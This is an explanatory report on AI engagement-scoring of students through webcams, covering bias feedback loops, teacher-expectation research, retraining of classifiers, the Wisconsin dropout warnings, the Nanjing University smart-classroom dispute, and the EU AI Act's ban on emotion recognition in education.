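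The other results in the table are evidence against compounding. Idling carried over only weakly. With r at 0.12, the settled gap in the model would be 0.07, hardly more than the 0.06 from a single period. Help was correlated with learning in the same lesson (about 0.13) but did not predict more new skills in the next. If the benefit of a teacher's visit ends with the lesson, the harm from missing one probably does too.

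These figures have several limitations. A yes-or-no record of idling is a noisy measure, which makes carry-over look smaller than it is. If half the variation in the measure were noise, the true figure would be about 0.24, which is still low. Teachers also tend to visit struggling students, who would have learned less in the next lesson anyway, and this could hide a lasting benefit. Teachers recorded help in only about 4% of cases, so they may have left out many visits. Jin and colleagues chose classes whose teachers used the button relatively often, and they caution that repeated help may reflect lasting need more than habit.

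Early setbacks last longer where each course depends on the one before. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) estimated from the administrative records of 16,868 engineering students that passing at most one subject by the end of the second term raised the chance of dropping out within three years by 25 to 27 percentage points. A student who fails a prerequisite can't take the courses that build on it, so the shortfall widens without any further failure. No program had scored these students' engagement, but the result suggests that misjudging a student does more harm in an online course where every unit builds on the last than in one where the units stand alone.

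Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards should show teachers which students they have not visited recently, limit repeat visits, or prompt a quick check on everyone at the start of a lesson. A list of unvisited students doesn't use the engagement score, so bias in the score can't distort it.

### Do false expectations fade?

The idea that students come to fit their teachers' beliefs about them owes much to an experiment Rosenthal and Jacobson published in 1968. They told elementary-school teachers that a test had identified certain pupils as likely to make impressive progress, but they had picked those pupils at random. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils' IQ scores were 0.35 standard deviations higher than the others', according to Rubie-Davies and Hattie's *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*. As *Idea Technology and Ideology* points out, such a label can affect pupils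 only if it changes how the teacher behaves.

The experiment tested only raised expectations, so it provides little evidence about students with low scores. Its result has also been hard to replicate. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal found no effect at a second school and that only slightly more than a third of later replications found one.

Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* and concluded that the effects are real but typically small, and may be more likely to fade than to accumulate. The usual estimate is a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. If this is treated as a causal effect, an expectation one standard deviation too low would lower a student's results by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The model's k of 0.2 is at the top of this range and assumes that the teacher believes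 the score completely. If she gave it half the weight, k would be 0.05 to 0.1.

Rubie-Davies and Hattie report a larger average effect, 0.58 standard deviations across nine meta-analyses. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

According to Jussim's *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, four studies, including the original 1968 experiment, have directly examined whether the effects build up in classrooms over time. None found that they do, and all found at least some evidence that they fade. Jussim considers the theoretical arguments for accumulation and fading equally persuasive, so only data can settle the question. Likewise, only data can show whether the compounding that Thiering and colleagues predict occurs.

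Effects fade partly because teachers change their minds. Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Wang (2021), in *Adjusting expectations or maintaining first impressions?*, followed 2,536 New Zealand students and their 89 teachers through a school year. Students' maths results predicted teachers' later expectations more strongly than expectations predicted later results. They also cite a study of 1,199 Chinese secondary students in which, after allowing for current performance, teachers' expectations three to five months apart correlated at only 0.15 to 0.40. Teachers seem to drop most of a mistaken impression after a few months of test results.

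This correction might not happen with webcam scores. The New Zealand teachers could see how their students did in maths. An online teacher may have little evidence of engagement apart from the score, which has the same bias every week. Timmermans and colleagues also note that teachers can read ambiguous information as confirming what they already expect, which is a particular risk with a blank face on a video call.

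A student normally gets a fresh start with a new teacher, but a dashboard that stored last year's scores would take some of that away. Jussim expects only small effects to add up across the teachers a student has at one time. But those teachers formed their own opinions, whereas teachers who all used the same classifier would share its mistakes.

### Whose expectations, and about whom

An average effect can hide larger effects in some groups of students. Jussim and Harber allow that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among students from stigmatized groups. *The Role of Teachers' Expectations* cites research in which African American children were more susceptible to teachers' expectations than white children, and reports stronger effects early in the school year, when teachers don't yet know their students. An online teacher with a large class and many cameras off may never get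 to know the students much better than that.

Teachers differ too. Rubie-Davies and Hattie found that outcomes differed by 0.92 standard deviations between teachers who readily accepted stereotypes and those who did not, and by similar amounts in two other comparisons of teacher types. These figures come from only three research programmes, one of them Rubie-Davies's own, and they compare whole styles of teaching. Even so, k may be close to zero for most teachers and large for a few, and a school average would not reveal those few.

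An engagement score may not change teachers' expectations at all, but there is evidence that a diagnostic label can. *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems* (Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche, 2025) reports an experiment in which 413 German teachers read a description of a fictitious student, randomly assigned to include a diagnostic label or not. The label "learning disability" lowered some of the teachers' long-term expectations and led more of them to recommend a special school, but it did not change their stereotypes of the student. An engagement score carries less authority than a diagnosis, but teachers see a score every lesson rather than once.

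Some changes in teachers' behaviour do not wear off quickly. *A scalable empathic-mindset intervention reduces group disparities in school suspensions* describes a randomized trial with maths teachers in which the reduction in their students' suspensions persisted the next year, when nearly all the students had different maths teachers. This evidence is uncertain because the first-year reduction among the students whom the researchers could follow was 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 7.5, and the researchers had not planned the follow-up analysis in advance. In *Exploring the impact of teacher expectations on student behavior and academic performance*, marks kept rising over five tests after teachers were trained to change their expectations, but the paper describes this as an exception to nearly all earlier trials, where gains levelled off or declined.

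### When developers retrain the classifier

A prediction that influences what it predicts is called performative. A traffic app that recommends an empty road, for example, may fill it with cars. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses what happens when developers respond by repeatedly retraining the model on the new data. Its theorem shows that under some conditions, mainly that the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model, the process reaches a stable point where further retraining changes nothing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that this is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption is that the training loss is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. Neural networks generally violate it, so the theorem does not cover most engagement classifiers.

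Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simpler case that fits engagement labels well. Suppose the people who label new clips can see the classifier's current score and are partly swayed by it:

new score = a × rater's own judgement + c × old score

This has the same form as the model of the gap, with c in place of r. Repeated retraining settles at a / (1 − c) times the rater's own judgement if c is between 0 and 1, but never settles if c is 1 and a is above 0.

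Retraining can reduce an error in the scores if raters still use their own judgement. Suppose they average their own view and the score, so that a and c are both 0.5, and the classifier initially scores a student 0.4 of a level below the raters' own judgement. The next three versions will be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 of a level too low. But if the raters simply copy the score, a is 0 and c is 1, and the error stays at 0.4 however many times the classifier is retrained.

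Hardt also shows that developers can control strong feedback by adding a penalty on large predictions during training. With a at 0.5 and c at 1.2, the scores would keep growing under ordinary retraining. A penalty that halves both numbers, to 0.25 and 0.6, makes the scores settle at 0.625 times the rater's judgement. They are then too close together but still in the right order.

Hardt uses "stable signal" for the part of the label that does not depend on the model, and this part can be wrong. If raters overrate women whether or not they see a score, retraining preserves that bias. A classifier can therefore be stable, meaning that retraining does not change it, without being accurate or fair.

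Retraining is more worrying in combination with the other loops. Once a real gap opens between men and women, gender becomes a better clue to engagement, and a retrained classifier may rely on it more. Its bias against equally engaged men then grows. Suppose the bias equals 0.3 plus half the current gap. With k still at 0.2, the model becomes

next gap = (r + 0.1) × current gap + 0.06

If r is 0.9, the total is exactly 1, and the gap grows without limit instead of settling at 0.6. These numbers are also invented, but they show how two loops that are each fairly harmless alone could compound.

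Developers can avoid much of this growth in error. The raters who labelled DAiSEE saw no engagement scores, so a classifier retrained on DAiSEE repeats the biases in those labels but adds none from earlier scores. Developers who collect new footage from live classes should have it labelled by people who have not seen the scores. Earlier scores could still affect the footage itself, because students who have been scored for months may behave differently on camera.

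### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools have used early-warning systems long enough for researchers to study their long-term effects. These systems use school records to predict which pupils may drop out. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023. Each year it estimated the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 pieces of information such as test scores, race and family income. It labelled about 11% of these pupils high-risk.

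Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared pupils who had nearly the same score but different labels because they fell on either side of a cutoff. They estimated that labelling a pupil high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that labelling a pupil moderate-risk rather than low-risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

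If a high-risk label had lowered expectations and the harm had built up through high school, fewer of the labelled pupils should have graduated about four years after the last label. The lower end of the interval suggests that a fall of more than about two points in their graduation rate is unlikely. The labels may still have discouraged some pupils while bringing help to others, and the result applies only to pupils near a cutoff. School counsellors used the predictions mainly when pupils entered ninth grade, so this tests an occasional label rather than one that a teacher sees every day.

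The Wisconsin scores could have created a missed-help loop. Among pupils with an 80% chance of graduating on time, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. Schools that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have reached white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether this widened existing inequalities. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores, which makes it hard to find out.

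The state also retrained its models every year on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. In time, these would include pupils who had received help because of earlier labels. If the help worked, more pupils with high-risk profiles would graduate, so the new model would flag fewer pupils like them, and schools might withdraw help that had been working. Perdomo and colleagues did not test for this. A program that predicts which pupils will lose focus later in a lesson would have the same problem. An engagement classifier avoids it if its label describes the same ten seconds as the video, because nothing the teacher does afterwards changes that label.

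Randomized trials of early-warning systems have been shorter. In the largest that Perdomo and colleagues describe, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but there was no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports fewer course failures in the same trial. A one-year trial can show whether warnings help at first, but not whether a difference between groups keeps growing.

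Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well by looking only at pupils' schools and districts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "much more actionable". It would also avoid giving individual pupils a label that could shape teachers' expectations.

### A study that would test compounding

Alerts on a screen are easy to assign at random, although random assignment is often not feasible for programmes that support students (*Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, 2025). Researchers could run the same classifier in many live online classes for a full year. Teachers would see the scores in a randomly chosen half of the classes. In the other half, the cameras would still run but the software would hide the scores. If the gap between men and women widens more in the classes with visible scores, the scores are the likely cause. Comparing the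 two sets of classes would also reveal any harm that affects both men and women.

The researchers would also need to measure engagement without the classifier, for example by asking spot questions about the lesson. Showing that students with low scores later got poor marks would not be enough, because a reasonably accurate score could predict poor marks without causing them. Teachers' expectations also predict results. *Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance* finds that English teachers' expectations accounted for 78% of the variation in pupils' results at age 11 and 85% at age 14, but most of that presumably reflects how well teachers know their pupils.

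Within the classes that see scores, the software could hide a random fifth of the alerts, which is defensible as long as nobody knows whether alerts help. Comparing shown with hidden alerts would measure how much missing help harms students who really had stopped following, and how a false alert affects students who were following all along, including through the teacher's expectations. Tracking both groups over the next weeks would show how fast each effect fades, which would give an estimate of r.

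The course of the gap itself offers a check. Hardt shows that three successive steps are enough to identify the strength of feedback in a process of this form, provided it stays constant:

r = (third gap − second gap) / (second gap − first gap)

If the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.09 and then to 0.105, the second increase is half the first (0.015 / 0.03 = 0.5). Real measurements are too noisy to estimate this ratio from only three gaps, so researchers would want to measure the gap every few weeks.

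Detecting mild accumulation of errors would take a much larger study than detecting severe compounding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, researchers would need about 350 students, divided equally between men and women and between visible and hidden scores. For a gap of 0.12, they would need about 8,700. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice because students in the same class resemble one another. A moderately sized study could therefore rule out severe compounding within a year or two, but mild accumulation could go undetected for a long time.

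The study should also keep the classifier fixed in some classes and retrain it in others, follow students into the next year with a new teacher, and include a rule for stopping early. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates, with uncertainty, whether a rule for triggering help widens or narrows outcome gaps between groups. The paper's data come from students' activity on a learning platform, but the same calculation would work for engagement alerts, and researchers could switch off the display if the gap began to widen.

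## Consent, monitoring and students' trust

Researchers would have to ask students for consent before scoring them for a year, and a school should do the same before using the scores every day. Consent means little if students can't safely refuse, and in a class the person asking often also gives the grades. Since February 2025, EU law has, with narrow exceptions, banned schools from using systems that infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or movements, whether or not the students consent. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering attention and interest.

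### Why refusing is hard

A student who wants to object to engagement scoring at the start of an online course has to consider what the teacher, who will also mark her essays, will think of her. Even a teacher who would never hold a refusal against anyone can't prove this in advance. If the student signs a consent form because refusing seems riskier, her signature doesn't show that she is comfortable with being scored.

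Refusals are also easy to see. If three students in a class of 30 refuse, the dashboard shows 27 scores and three blanks. A designer could disguise the refusals by also hiding the scores of a random fifth of the students who agreed, about five students. Only about 36% of the blanks would then belong to students who refused. But the software would have to hide the same students all term. If it picked a new fifth for every lesson, a student who had agreed would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being blank five lessons in a row, and the teacher would soon know who had refused.

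A student can also refuse to be scored by keeping her camera off, so that the program has no face to analyze. Depending on its design, the program then leaves her out, marks her absent or gives her the lowest score. The last two options penalize her automatically, and they treat a camera turned off because of a weak connection, or a brother asleep in the same room, as a lack of interest in the lesson.

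### What valid consent would take

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For an engagement score, "freely given" means that a student who refuses gets the same course and help. Someone other than the teacher should ask the students and keep the list of answers.

Consent also has to be specific to each use. A student who lets her teacher see her engagement score during a lesson has not agreed to let the university use it to grade her or evaluate the teacher, or use images of her face to train the next version of the program.

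Informed consent requires facts that schools do not always provide. Xiong Bingqi writes in *智慧教室不能沦为课堂监控工具* (2026), a commentary in Beijing Youth Daily, that there are no clear rules on which data smart classrooms collect, who may use them and how long they are kept. Students would also need to know how often the score is wrong. A student who agrees because she wants help when she is lost might reconsider if she learned that the program misses most students who have stopped following.

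Researchers can meet these conditions more easily than teachers. When Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, interviewed German schoolchildren about AI in class, one child agreed to take part but refused to be filmed. Because the researchers took notes instead and had no power over the child's grades, the child lost nothing by refusing. A teacher could offer a similar alternative, such as a short written question during the lesson, but if it works well, the school has less reason to score students' engagement.

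### What on-device processing solves

Developers have a technical reply to worries about privacy, which is to keep the video on the student's own device. Gutiérrez and colleagues did this in Ecuador with federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. In its usual form, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the adjusted weights. A server then averages them:

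new weights = Σ (n_k / N) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights from device k, n_k for the amount of data on that device and N for the total amount of data. The server never receives images from anyone's home. A system that deletes each frame as soon as it has computed the score gives similar protection against leaks and against a company later using the footage for another purpose.

Processing video on a student's laptop and deleting the footage do not change what the teacher learns. A student who does not want her teacher to know that she is bored gains nothing if her own laptop calculates the score and sends it to him. Deletion also makes it harder for her to dispute a low score, since nobody can check the footage. Showing the score only to her would meet her objection, but the teacher would then lose the information that developers promise him.

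The students in Ecuador rated the system's privacy highly, but they were easy to reassure. Gutiérrez and colleagues chose 150 of about 650 students in a faculty of technology, and say the students' familiarity with such tools made the system easier to adopt. Literature students or thirteen-year-olds might be warier.

### The dispute at Nanjing University

In autumn 2026, students at Nanjing University learned that the university would use newly upgraded classroom equipment to record attendance in some courses for a week. The dispute that followed concerned physical classrooms, but it shows what can happen when a university installs a scoring system before explaining it. *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王, 2026), a report from the Shanghai news site The Paper, describes a 31.52 million yuan contract covering 113 shared classrooms on the Xianlin campus. The tender documents specified face detection, face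 recognition, automatic headcounts and a "heads-up rate", the share of students whose heads are raised. According to China Digital Times, the system can reportedly also track whether the lecturer is sitting, standing or walking, and flag "sensitive words" in discussions.

A screenshot of a lecture hall with statistics underneath and a teacher's message to a class turned the notice into a national argument. The teacher told students that the recorded attendance would directly affect their marks and that they could even lose their exam result because of it. Students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent. Some feared that the university and its suppliers would hold their facial data, and some found it unpleasant to have their heads counted even without face recognition.

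The university replied on 4 November with a statement, which 中国科技网's *南京大学发布情况说明* (2026) reproduces.

| What students and reporters said | The university's reply |
|---|---|
| Attendance would count towards grades | This is untrue |
| The tender asked for face recognition | Without authorization, the system collects no facial data and recognizes no faces in teaching |
| The system shows a heads-up rate | The university no longer counts it |
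| The screenshot shows the system at work | Someone inspecting a class online took it at the Suzhou campus in May |
| The system records attendance | The university plans a trial this term, to inform teaching reform |
| Nobody asked the students | No direct reply; the project went through expert review and public tender |

The university said it dropped the heads-up rate because students now learn in more varied ways in class. In giving this reason, it conceded the critics' point that a student with a lowered head may be taking notes. The statement is less clear about past use. The commentator in 极目新闻's *南大启用智慧教室引争议，使用边界到底在哪里* (2026) asks whether the university's phrase "no longer" means that the system had been counting heads until then, and the screenshot suggests that it had, at least in one class. The promise about faces also depends on who can give the authorization. If the university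 can authorize itself, students have no say.

The reported threat concerned attendance, not how often students raised their heads, and the university denied it. But a student who received that message from her own teacher had good reason to believe it, and to sit up straight in case the teacher also checked the head-raising rate. 马 (2026), in *公众为何对“大学抬头率”这么敏感*, a commentary in The Beijing News, notes that universities in such cases may follow every purchasing rule and still not consult staff and students.

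### A rate of 92.63%

The screenshot listed 159 expected students, 95 present and 70 late, with an attendance rate of 59.75% and a heads-up rate of 92.63%. The heads-up rate implies that 88 of the 95 people present had their heads up. Dividing by all 159 expected students instead would have given a rate of 55%.

Designers of online engagement scores must decide how to count students whose cameras are off. If they leave these students out, the class score will be too high when bored students are the ones who turn their cameras off. If they count them as disengaged, the score will be too low when students keep their cameras off out of shyness. Either way, a difference in scores between two classes or two weeks may reflect how many students had their cameras on rather than how engaged they were.

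A high rate of raised heads is also poor evidence of attention once students know that someone is counting. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of a class is paying attention, and that 80% of the attentive students and 40% of the others have their heads up. The rate is then 64%, and a student with a raised head has a 75% chance of being attentive. If the university announces that the rate matters, 95% of the attentive students and 90% of the others might raise their heads. The rate would rise to 93%, about what the screenshot showed, with no increase in attention. A student with a raised head would then have a 61% chance of being attentive, barely above the 60% for the whole class, so the teacher would learn almost nothing from seeing one. Nobody outside the hall knows whether the students in the screenshot were performing.

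### Who performs, and for whom

Some evidence suggests that students do behave this way. 马 cites 2025 reporting that students at Chinese universities had been told to keep their heads up at all costs because cameras were filming. *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), describes a philosophy lecturer whose electronic sign-in system showed three students missing. An inspector called the roll and found ten missing, so the system had counted at least seven absent students as present. Students can fake attention more easily than attendance, because they need only look at the front.

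Teachers also have reasons to perform. According to 中国新闻周刊, one school at Wuhan University gives attendance and heads-up rates a combined weight of 30% when it evaluates teaching. A lecturer who ranks in the university's bottom ten twice in a row is barred from leading a course the following term. At a university in Henan, inspectors visit every class, and the faculty posts low heads-up rates in a staff group chat. Both universities relied on human inspectors, so the pressure predates AI, but software makes it easy to measure these rates throughout every lecture.

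A psychology lecturer told the magazine that her students look up when she talks about friendship and love, and lose interest when she turns to theory. If her job depended on the share of students looking up, she could raise it by teaching less theory. The philosophy lecturer estimates his own rate at about 10% and is not worried, because his favourite teachers at university did no better. Under a rule like Wuhan's, he would have to worry about his rate or change how he teaches.

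*大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控* (2026), a commentary from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), mentions a university that credits its monitoring system with raising attendance by 16% and attention by 14%. The commentary gives no method for either figure. If the system measured attention by counting raised heads, the second figure may show only that students had learned to raise their heads for the system.

Universities can reduce this pressure by attaching no consequences to the numbers. 中国新闻周刊 describes a university in Shaanxi with cameras in all its multimedia classrooms, where the data affect neither teachers' pay and promotion nor students' grades. Students there have less to gain by acting attentive, but they still have to trust the university to keep this policy. In Nanjing, a single teacher's message undermined that kind of trust.

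### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. It makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but not for students who consent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that the ban applies to these two settings because workers and students are in a weak position.

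The guidelines apply the ban to students of any age and to online, in-person and mixed teaching. The Commission gives these examples.

| System in education | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition that infers students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Emotion recognition that assesses students' well-being or motivation | Yes |
| Eye tracking in an online exam, to catch forbidden material | No |
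| The same exam software, if it also detects anxiety | Yes |
| Software that notices students messaging each other during an online lecture | No |
| A language app with emotion recognition that a school requires | Yes |
| The same app, used outside any institution | No |
| Emotion recognition in role play for trainee actors or teachers, if it can't affect their evaluation | No |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system to which this ban does not apply may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

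Most engagement classifiers probably fall within the ban, but a developer could argue otherwise. The Act's list of emotions includes happiness, anger and shame, but not attention, and detecting an obvious gesture, such as a turned head, does not count as emotion recognition. A developer could claim that a program based on gaze and posture only records where students look. According to the European Commission, however, the ban applies as soon as someone uses the gesture to infer an emotion or intention, and both terms should be read broadly. The Commission also mentions monitoring learners' "attention or engagement" as a use of emotion recognition. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, goes further and gives as its example of a banned system one that simply monitors the attention of students or teachers.

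The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. If the court took a narrower view, a university could perhaps count raised heads but not report the count as a measure of attention.

The ban would probably cover class averages. The European Commission exempts systems that gauge the general mood of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions, but an engagement average usually starts with a score for each student, so the program infers individual emotions before it averages. Scores from quiz answers and page views seem safer, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics. Scores that also use the way a student types could still be covered, since the Commission counts typing style as biometric.

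Fatigue is another awkward case because the Act treats it as a physical state, not an emotion. A program may therefore be lawful if it reports half-closed eyes as tiredness but unlawful if it reports them as boredom.

### Exceptions and the changes of 2026

The medical exception is narrow. A school may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic student, for example, but not to look for burnout or depression across a class. The safety exception covers protecting life and health. The European Commission also expects a school to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and forbids it to reuse the data for other purposes. A teacher who wants to know which students have stopped following the lesson can't rely on either exception.

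The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes two new bans on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent or of children. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern engagement scores.

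The postponed rules matter more to schools. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it remains legal, and developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. These duties will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, so a school that uses such a system under the medical exception must wait 16 months longer for those protections. The Act's transparency rules still apply from 2 August 2026, as originally planned.

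Cooley reports that another amendment will let developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary, and that lawmakers rejected a looser proposal. The law treats data on disability as sensitive, and developers need it to check for errors that affect disabled students. The rule protects students who would rather not disclose a disability, but it may also make errors that affect them harder to find.

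### What German students and teachers said

Nagashima and colleagues interviewed 16 students, aged 14 on average, and 15 teachers who did not know them. Each person saw eight illustrated stories about AI in a classroom, such as a program that picks tasks or shares a student's data with the teacher. Every story had a good ending and a bad one. The researchers matched students' and teachers' comments on the same topic, which produced 55 pairs, some in agreement and some not. None of the stories was about webcam scores, and the team expected few participants to have used such software, so the answers are first reactions to an idea.

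Students and teachers both doubted that AI could judge students correctly, and both wanted people to be able to overrule it. Students trusted their teachers more than the software because teachers know them, but many teachers expected students to trust the software more. One teacher thought students might see a computer's choice of groups as fairer, since students know that teachers use groups to separate troublemakers.

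A teacher who mistakenly believes that students trust automated engagement scores more than they trust her may rely on the scores when students would prefer that she talk to them.

Students wanted to know what data the software shared and with whom. They would let their own teacher see their data to get help, but worried about parents and classmates seeing it. Several teachers did not want to let students choose whether to share it. One expected the weakest students to refuse, leaving her with data only on "the good ones". Another suggested that a student who does not know about the alerts might feel less pressure. Withholding this information might well make students calmer, but it would also prevent them from giving informed consent.

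Letting students opt out can make a class look more engaged than it is, because disengaged students may be more likely to refuse. Suppose 12 of 30 students have stopped following the lesson, and nine of them refuse to be scored, along with three of the 18 who are still following. Even a perfect classifier would then count three of the 18 scored students as disengaged, or 17%, when the true figure for the class is 40%. The teacher could correct this only by asking the class in some other way or by making scoring compulsory.

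Students and teachers both disliked constant monitoring. Students said school already put them under pressure. A teacher with four years' experience feared that walking over to a student after an alert would look like an accusation, and preferred to go round the whole room. On a video call, a student who received a private message right after yawning would be just as likely to connect the two.

### Would accuracy be enough?

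Part of the distrust concerns mistakes, and better software, such as a classifier that rarely confused thinking with daydreaming, would reduce it. One 14-year-old told Nagashima and colleagues about mistyping an answer, after which the system moved on to a new task about ten seconds later, as if the typo had shown a gap in knowledge. Teachers worried about programs that set tasks too hard for a child. Another student liked the idea of AI that points out things worth learning.

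Other objections would remain even if the classifier were perfect. Students wanted to choose their own partners for group work even if the software identified a better match. The students in Nanjing who disliked having their heads counted did not say that the count was wrong. An accurate score is also more likely to reveal a student's boredom when she wants to keep it private.

Some of the teachers thought their relationship with students matters more than the technology. One with 28 years' experience said that students' fear of monitoring depends on the teacher's personality and on whether they trust her. Nagashima and colleagues agree that care and empathy can build trust where correct decisions alone may not. The evidence is thin because it is mostly teachers' accounts of how their students would feel. One student did say that disliking a teacher was a reason not to communicate with them,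 which suggests that a score would be least welcome when the teacher knows little about the student.

High trust in the software would not by itself be a good sign. Teachers in the Greek grading experiment distrusted AI but still deferred to its harsh marks, so watching what students do when they have a real choice would be a better test than asking them. Researchers could tell half of a group that a classifier is right 70% of the time and the other half that a better version is right 90% of the time, if both figures are true. Within each half, they could promise some students that nobody else will see their score and tell the rest that the teacher will see it too. If the better version persuaded many more students to turn their cameras on, accuracy would matter. If the promise of privacy had the larger effect, developers would do better to change who sees the score. For either comparison,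 detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of students who turn their cameras on would take about 700 students.

Trust also affects accuracy. Students who distrust the system can keep their cameras off or stare at the screen, which gives the program less useful information. An accurate classifier may therefore become inaccurate when a school imposes it on unwilling students.
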